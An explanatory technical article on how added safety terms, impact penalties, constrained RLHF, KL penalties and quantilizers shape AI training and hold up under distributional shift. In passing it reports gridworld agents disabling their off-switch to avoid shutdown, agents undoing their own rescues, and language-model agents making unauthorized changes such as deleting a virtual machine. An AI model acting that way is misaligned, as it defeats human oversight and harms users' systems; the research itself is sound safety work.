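# Safety, humility and interpretability terms in training objectives, and robustness to distributional shift

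## Training objectives, added terms and distributional shift

Most modern AI systems acquire their behaviour through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise or lower a measured quantity called the training objective. The objective may count errors on a set of examples, or add up points for actions in a game or a warehouse. It stands in for what the designers want, and usually covers little beyond the task. Researchers have therefore proposed adding terms that penalize harm, reward accurate admissions of uncertainty, or make a system easier for people to inspect. Researchers also study, separately, whether behaviour learned under any objective persists when circumstances change. The two subjects are connected because an added term can shape a system only in the situations where training applies it.

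### Loss, reward, return and policy

For a system that makes predictions, designers usually choose a loss: a number that measures how far the system's output for an input $x$ falls from the correct answer $y$. Training lowers the average loss over many examples. For a system that acts, such as a robot or a game-playing program, the common method is reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the system finds itself in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number, the reward $r$. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, $\pi$. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, which is the reward summed over time:

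$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the situations that come up in training.

An objective that covers only part of a large environment in effect gives the rest no weight, so a tiny gain on the task can justify a great deal of damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers could add a penalty for that, but the room holds many other things the robot could damage, including electrical sockets and the walls, and nobody can list them all. On this account, the designers should have written an objective closer to "perform task X subject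 to common-sense constraints on the environment".

### A weight, a limit, or different situations

Suppose the designers can at least measure some of the damage. Let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total harm that a policy does during training, for instance the number of things it breaks. They can subtract it from the return with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) - \lambda\, C(\pi)$$

Or they can set a ceiling $d$ and let the system do as well as it can underneath it:

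$$\text{maximize } J(\pi) \ \text{ subject to } \ C(\pi) \le d$$

Or they can keep the objective and change what the system meets in training, replacing the original mix of situations $p$ with a mix $q$ that contains the cases they worry about:

$$\text{maximize } J_q(\pi) \ \text{ instead of } \ J_p(\pi)$$

For convex (bowl-shaped) problems, weighting a term and putting a ceiling on it are nearly equivalent, because the right weight, if anyone knows it, gives the same answer as the ceiling. Deep learning problems are rarely convex. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which no weight works. The task is to make $\cos x$ as small as possible, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Replacing the limit with a weighted penalty means minimizing $\cos x + c \sin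 x$ instead. For any weight $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at $x = 0$, where $\sin x$ is well within the limit but $\cos x$ is as large as possible. At $c = 1$ both endpoints are minima, so no weight gives $x = \pi/6$.

Even a suitable weight only sets how much task performance to trade for less harm, and developers must train the model to find out how much harm remains. Ramirez and colleagues replicate an earlier experiment that required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero. Finding a weight that met this requirement took seven full training runs. They also raise a concern about accountability, which is that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement just as raising an explicit limit on harm does, yet can pass for routine tuning.

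A language model that must never give unsafe answers may still end up giving a few if doing so makes it modestly more helpful, even though this tradeoff is not written anywhere in its training objective.

A common remedy is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the system exceeds the ceiling and lowering it when the system is below the ceiling. Ramirez and colleagues don't want to turn every concern into a ceiling, and they accept a fixed weight for soft preferences. They also concede that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data.

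Changing the training situations also has problems. If the designers know how often each input $x$ will occur in use, they can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. Amodei and colleagues point out that the resulting estimate becomes very unstable unless the two distributions are close. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which nobody can test without answers from the new setting. New situations also don't help without a suitable objective. A robot that trains among vases, with no penalty for breaking them, learns to ignore the damage.

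### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. A situation unlike those in training is called out-of-distribution. Amodei and colleagues give the example of speech recognizers trained on clean recordings, which do very badly on noisy ones and often report high confidence in their mistakes. They therefore want systems that often perform well under shift and can detect when they are performing badly.

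*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, collects real-world cases of distributional shift. Networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Investigators found that the 2018 collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, was partly due to the car's inability to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk. Plaut also counts "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a language model's refusals, as a distributional shift, though an adversary causes this one deliberately.

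His central example is a robot that learns to make coffee. Throughout training, the counter holds only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is put to use, there is a vase on the counter. The robot's training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

The robot's uncertainty about the vase is clearly epistemic, meaning that more information could remove it, since the robot's owner could resolve it with one word. The chance in a coin toss is aleatoric uncertainty, which more information does not remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) stresses that this distinction depends on the choice of model, because what counts as chance in one description of a problem may be learnable in another.

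But "more information" can mean more examples of the same kind or examples of a new kind. Young (2026), in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all training examples come from one region, where the answers are coin flips, while a hidden bit determines the answer in a second region. A billion more examples from the first region would not change the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second would remove it. Likewise, the robot learns nothing about vases from another year of coffee tasks on clear counters. Young also finds that when a small share of the training examples comes from the second region, that share must be at least roughly $1/n$ for a training set of size $n$ to help much. A vase on one counter in a million is therefore of little use to a robot that trains on ten thousand counters.

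### Plaut's argument, and its limits

Plaut reasons that a system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or nobody would have deployed it. If it then behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and deployment. He also argues that such differences are inevitable for systems in the open world, and he considers three ways of coping with them that he thinks are worthwhile but insufficient.

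Broader training is the obvious remedy, and Plaut grants that adding vases to the training kitchen would solve this particular problem. But no designer can cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and the world keeps changing, so a robot may eventually meet something that did not exist when its training ended.

Systems sometimes generalize correctly from the data they have, but Plaut argues that the vase case contains no correct generalization to find, because the data fit all three answers. This point is central to his argument, and it holds only for a robot that has no other information. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving an agent a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, reasoning that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot with that belief would spare the vase. So, very probably, would one built on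 a language model trained on a lot of text about vases. Neither example refutes Plaut, who says only that the robot cannot tell "without additional information", and a prior is additional information. But such information does reduce the number of ambiguities. How many remain is an empirical question, and a hard one for language models. Plaut notes that their original training data are vast and mostly unpublished, so outsiders struggle to say what counts as out-of-distribution.

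Constant supervision is impractical because there are too few people to watch every system, and people react too slowly to approve each action before it happens. A second AI system could supervise instead, but it may also misjudge unfamiliar situations.

Plaut proposes that an agent detect when it is uncertain or out-of-distribution, ask for help, and meanwhile do nothing or fall back on something safe. He concedes that an agent with bad aims would not ask. He intends the method to help train an agent to have the right aims, not to catch one that already has the wrong ones. The agent may also fail to detect its uncertainty. Engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, but Young proves that under some training conditions the disagreement can vanish while the real uncertainty remains.

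Plaut lists some failures that the argument does not cover. Faults already present in training are not failures to generalize, whether testers missed them because they were rare or saw them and judged them acceptable. Several agents can cause harm by interacting, even if each behaves safely on its own. Privacy problems seem largely unrelated to distributional shift. One might add that "shift is inevitable" is a weaker claim than "harmful shift is inevitable", since most unfamiliar counters contain nothing worth worrying about, and people will soon switch off an agent that asks about every new mug.

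### Where the agenda came from

Much of this had been written down by 2016. *Concrete Problems* listed five research problems, including side effects and robustness to distributional shift, and suggested that a system in a situation it can't handle well might ask a human. It also noted that the system may not know what to ask, and that in an emergency there may be no time. Google's *bringing precision to ai safety* (2016), the blog post that announced the paper, described the five as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

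In the same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight research topics from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They divided the work into specifying the right objective and building systems that stay safe when the objective is somewhat wrong. One topic, inductive ambiguity identification, is the general form of the coffee robot's problem. The aim is to make a system notice when its training data leave the answer open, and consult a person only then. They took the topic's name from a 2014 agenda that Soares and Fallenstein drafted at the same institute.

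Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned in 2014 that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extremes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls for machines that are unsure of their objective and look to people for evidence about it. Plaut builds on the same idea that an agent has a reason to ask when it does not know its true objective.

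### What an added term can and cannot do

The proposed terms can be grouped by purpose. A safety term penalizes or limits harm separately from task success, for example by lowering the score for each broken object. A humility term rewards a system for admitting uncertainty accurately, declining to act, or asking for help. An interpretability term rewards a system for being easier to inspect, so that people have some chance of spotting a wrong goal before it does damage.

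None of them settles what the system learns, and the reason is almost arithmetical. Take two policies that choose the same actions in every state that training can reach. They earn the same return $J$ and incur the same harm $C$, so they score equally on $J - \lambda C$ for every value of $\lambda$, and they pass or fail any ceiling together. If they differ only in kitchens with vases, the objective gives no ground for preferring either, and accidents of the learning process decide between them. A designer who charges the coffee robot a thousand points per broken vase, in a kitchen without vases, has changed nothing. (A system that plans by consulting the objective at the moment of acting would do better, provided it can foresee the breakage. A trained policy carries only the habits that the objective produced.)

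Imperfect measurement adds a second gap. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a person at a button to confirm success. Such data "suggest, but do not precisely specify" the goal, since an object that fools all three scores as well as real food. A harm penalty that relies on the same camera has the same weakness. Humility terms target these gaps most directly, because they reward a system for detecting its own uncertainty. But training also teaches the system when to ask for guidance, so it may fail to ask in unfamiliar situations where it needs to.

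## Penalties for side effects

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, is a safety term that lowers a robot's reward for any change it makes to its surroundings, so designers don't have to list the bad changes. It builds into the objective the prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes such penalties as a coarse substitute for the part of the reward that designers find hardest to write, which is how to treat everything outside the task.

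The penalty needs something to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as separate choices. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline, a state the world might have been in, and the deviation measure $d$ gives the distance between the actual state and the baseline. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that distance.

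### The weight in the vase case

Suppose the robot with a vase in its path can take a short route, which earns 1.0 and breaks the vase, or a long route, which earns 0.8 and breaks nothing. If the broken vase counts as an impact of 1, the short route is worth $1.0 - \lambda$ and the long route 0.8, so the robot takes the long route only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

A very large weight $\lambda$ stops the robot from doing its task, because moving the box is also a change and is penalized. If moving it counts as an impact of 0.3, the long route scores $0.8 - 0.3\lambda$. Standing still scores 0, so the robot stands still when the weight is above about 2.7. The useful weights lie between 0.2 and 2.7.

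That range shrinks as the task becomes more disruptive. If the task has an impact of $u$ on either route, the robot takes the long route only when $\lambda$ is above 0.2 and below $0.8/u$. Once $u$ reaches 4, no such weight exists, and as the designer raises $\lambda$ from zero, the robot goes straight from breaking the vase to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. They assume that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, which is reasonable for omelettes but not guaranteed for other tasks.

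### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. This works if the agent is the only thing that changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes that other people make, and can reduce its penalty by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this interference with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalized for departures from the starting state takes it off the belt.

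A second baseline, inaction, is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline causes a problem when an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline and the agent receives a penalty at every step. The agent can collect its reward and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

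*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by reversing it.

Comparing single steps misses delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the break. Simulating two futures fixes this. One begins with the agent's action and the other with a step of inaction, and the agent does nothing afterward in either. The vase breaks only in the first, and the agent receives a penalty for the difference when it acts.

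### Relative reachability

An obvious deviation measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Its flaw is that one irreversible act already incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many states the agent has put out of reach. They first define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

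$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance does not matter and $R$ is simply the probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability compares the actual state $s$ with the baseline $s'$ and averages the loss over all $n$ states $z$ of the environment. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ counts any gain as zero:

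$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z} \big[R(s'; z) - R(s; z)\big]_+$$

To compute the penalty, the agent starts by treating every state as unreachable from every other. Each time it sees a move from one state to another, it updates the shortest known paths that run through that move. It then compares how reachable each state is from the baseline state and from its actual state, and averages only the losses in reachability.

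Suppose a room has two vases, the agent can walk anywhere and break either vase, and $\gamma_r = 1$. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the other puts half of the remaining states out of reach and adds 1/4. The measure therefore distinguishes one broken vase from two, but each further vase adds half as much penalty as the last. With more vases in the room, the tenth broken vase would add only about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, which could correct this if somebody supplies the weights.

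### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the list of states with a list of goals. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which may have nothing to do with the task. For each of them the agent learns a Q-value, $Q_i(s,a)$: the return it could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then acted as well as possible for that goal. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty and the adjusted reward are

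$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

In the gridworld experiments, each auxiliary reward function $R_i$ assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. As the agent explores, it updates every $Q_i$ after each move towards the reward under $R_i$ plus the discounted value of the best next action. To score an action, it adds up the absolute differences between each $Q_i$ for that action and the same $Q_i$ for doing nothing, then divides by the total for doing nothing so that the units of the random rewards cancel.

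Random goals can help protect a vase because breaking it rules out every state with an intact vase, and almost any random goal gives some of those states a high value. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough in a gridworld where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains in ability, because an agent can gain ability by preventing its own shutdown. An agent that has been switched off can pursue almost no goal, so when people are about to switch it off, disabling the off-switch increases its abilities relative to doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

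The division also makes it easy to see when the weight $\lambda$ is too high. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which every $Q_i$ is zero. The penalty before division then equals the divisor, so reaching a goal worth 1 yields $1 - \lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda > 1$ never goes to the goal.

### Gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested each baseline with each measure on small boards where the agent moves one square at a time. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the bad behaviour. On the sushi board, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the board with the vase on a belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while discounted relative reachability with the inaction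 baseline scored 0. On these two boards, these penalties caused the bad behaviour. On a third board, where taking the short path leaves a box permanently stuck in a corner, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and both measures came close to 1 with every baseline. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well on all three boards.

However, the team tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each combination and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The experiment shows that a good weight exists for these boards, but a designer without that score would have to find it another way.

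Turner and colleagues used a single weight, 0.67, and 30 random goals for their AUP agents on five boards. All the agents in this table planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board, except the one with no penalty.

| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP | AUP, starting-state baseline | AUP, inaction baseline | AUP, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
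| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

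The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and absolute differences. A model-free version of AUP failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, and because it could still disable the switch after that step, the measured difference was tiny.

### SafeLife

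These boards have a few dozen states at most, and computing reachability between all pairs of states is infeasible in much larger environments. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Green patterns are fragile and earn no points. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

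Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, then ran them on 100 test levels of each type. On building tasks in a static world, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 cut side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42. At a weight of 2, side effects fell to 0.13 and task completion to 0.27.

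The penalty did much worse in levels where yellow cells keep appearing at random. On removal tasks there, a weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to restore the original board. This is the same failure as in the sushi problem, but these levels were not designed to produce it. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a weight of 0.1 reduced its success rate from 64% to under 7% and did not reduce the damage to green patterns.

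Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. A small network learned to compress views of the board into one number, which AUP used as the reward to preserve. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP caused 28% as many side effects on an easy building task and 63% as many on a more crowded one, where it also earned less reward. It reduced side effects by only about a quarter on a removal task. On the task with randomly appearing cells, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 11% more reward, while the agent with the starting-state penalty usually earned none.

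That last result counts against the idea that safety must reduce performance, at least for agents that are far from optimal. But the team tested these agents on the same eight levels used in training. In separate runs on the easy building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though AUP still beat the unpenalized agent even when every episode used a new level. The team could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight. When the penalty weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

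### Failures and replies

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive for the agent to undo its effects, even when undoing them would be good. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind may knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and others proposed returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it has no incentive to undo the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough for this may also outweigh later harms, that many tasks have no finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They would rather forbid the agent to undo the consequences of achieving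 its goal and let it undo its other effects, but this requires a causal map of the environment and a task with a definite end.

Comparing with inaction deals with interference, provided that doing nothing is a sensible default. In a car on a motorway, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the car would crash anyway, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Wainwright and Eckersley worry that the agent may decide that the least disruptive thing is to stop steering. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* partly defends the baseline, arguing that it need not be safe because its purpose is to represent what happens by default and so separate out harms the agent didn't cause. The paper leaves open how to choose a baseline. An engineer could write a safe default such as "follow the road", but would need a new one for each kind of task.

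Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of weights that make the agent useful and safe may be so narrow that the designer skips it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. In the vase example, if the task has an impact of 3.9, only weights between 0.2 and about 0.205 are in that range.

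Sometimes no weight helps because the measure doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. AUP can reflect such differences if the designers choose meaningful auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues suggest reusing what an agent learned in earlier jobs, such as handling vases or cleaning. This is promising but loses some of the original appeal, since the designers are again deciding what matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a design that keeps the stepwise baseline and penalizes only negative effects. This avoids penalizing helpful changes, but in the gridworlds an AUP agent penalized only for losses disabled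 its off-switch.

Chaotic environments cause a related problem. If any movement eventually alters the weather, every action has an enormous impact, so an agent that predicts these effects well has more reason to stay still than one that predicts them badly. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. Wainwright and Eckersley do something similar when they score agents in SafeLife, but not when they train them.

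### Language-model agents

Researchers have done little to apply general impact penalties to language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as file editors or email. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on risky actions by such agents consists of evaluations or of guards outside the model. Yet these agents do cause unwanted side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the requested goal. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine while working on a cloud-computing task.

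*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests an explicit side-effect penalty on agents that do one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. With the penalty, the share of favours set up as traps that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers had identified harm to the absent team in advance and penalised it, so the experiment provides little evidence about harms that nobody listed.

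*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the method most similar to AUP. It changes how an agent chooses among candidate actions, not how the agent is trained. Several weaker models score each candidate, and the penalty adds up how far those scores differ from the scores of a cautious fallback action. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a safe step, which keeps violations near a rate that the user chooses.

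A test of one penalty method used a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with labels for unethical acts, in ten runs of 100 steps. Without a penalty, the agent committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of steps and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, it committed violations in 12.7% of steps and earned 55.5. With a target of 5%, it committed them in 6.2% of steps and earned 39.5. In a coding test, the method also kept the rate of deliberately planted vulnerabilities near the target, though the agent solved fewer problems.

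This is a good way to choose a weight, but it needs somebody to recognize a violation after each step, and in the game the fallback was whichever action had the fewest violations. The scoring models might penalize a harm nobody had listed, but the weight would not rise in response. Overman and Bayati also concede that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

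## Limits on harm and on departure from a trusted policy

A designer who can measure harm can state how much is acceptable and let training find the weight of the penalty on harm. If nobody can measure the harm, the designer can instead keep the system close to a policy that people already trust. Developers of language models have used both methods.

### How the weight adjusts

Constrained reinforcement learning maximizes the return $J$ under a ceiling $d$ on the expected cost $C$. The Lagrangian method combines the two in one objective:

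$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current weight $\lambda$, the multiplier, and updating the multiplier with a small step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the robot earns 1.0 for a short route that breaks a vase and 0.8 for a long route that breaks nothing, and $d$ allows one broken vase in ten trips. With $\lambda$ at 0, the robot always takes the short route, so it breaks 0.9 more vases per trip than the limit allows. If $\eta$ is 0.05, $\lambda$ rises by 0.045 at each update and passes 0.2 at the fifth. The long route is then better, so the robot breaks nothing and $\lambda$ falls by 0.005 per update until the short route is better again. Over many updates, the robot takes the short route about a tenth of the time. No fixed weight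 reliably produces this mix, because the robot always breaks the vase when the weight is below 0.2 and never does when it is above.

### Safe RLHF

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but much more harmful.

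Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers to rank answers once for helpfulness and again for harmlessness, and to mark an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. These workers agreed with one another somewhat more often (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than workers who gave a single overall preference (61.7%). The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model, whose score should be positive for a harmful answer and negative for a harmless one.

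Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that no answer to any prompt has a positive cost, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead and adjusted the multiplier as above. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful.

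They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting answers below those produced with the moving multiplier.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the multiplier wasn't the only cause of the drop to 2.45%. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded to its training. In the later rounds, the cost model misclassified the safety of about one answer in seven.

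### What a limit on the average allows

If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero because the nine harmless answers offset the harmful one.

Rare disasters are a bigger problem. An answer with a harm score of 1,000 that the model gives once in a million conversations raises the average by only 0.001. It will also probably never appear in the batches of answers that training uses to estimate the average, and if it doesn't, the multiplier can't adjust for it.

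Some successors to Safe RLHF change what the limit applies to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a 2025 method that replaces the limit on the average cost with a guarantee that should hold with high probability, and RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD's approach seems more relevant to rare disasters, since two policies can have the same average cost but very different worst cases. Both methods are limited by the accuracy of the cost model, and neither can account for harms that the training prompts never elicit.

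Other successors mostly aim to enforce the limit more easily or with fewer computing resources. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for the memory and computation it needs to train three models (the reward model, the cost model and the language model). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the multiplier, but its language-model experiment uses a network of only 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B.

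### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer who cannot measure harm may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Training can then penalize departure from this reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

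It is zero when the two policies give every answer $y$ the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference rarely gives. A side-effect penalty discourages changes to the world, whereas this one discourages unusual behaviour. The objective is

$$\text{maximize } \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

and the policy that maximizes it has a simple form:

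$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can check the solution by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses the same algebra to interpret the reference policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

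Suppose the reference gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The odds of the second answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is about 2.7, and the second answer's probability rises to about 0.23. At $\beta = 0.2$ the multiplier is about 148, and the probability rises to about 0.94.

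The optimal policy never gives an answer that the reference never gives, however large its reward. But there is little protection against answers that the reference gives very rarely. If the reference gives a terrible answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it $14\beta$ above everything else, the optimal policy gives it more than half the time.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the quantilizer, which caps how much more likely any action can become than under the reference policy. It ranks the reference policy's actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1%.

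The bound on harm takes two steps. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$ under the reference, so rescaling them to sum to 1 divides each probability by $q$. The other actions drop to zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

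$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_q}\big[c(a)\big] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[c(a)\big]$$

If the reference causes a disaster once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand actions, even if disasters earn a very high reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

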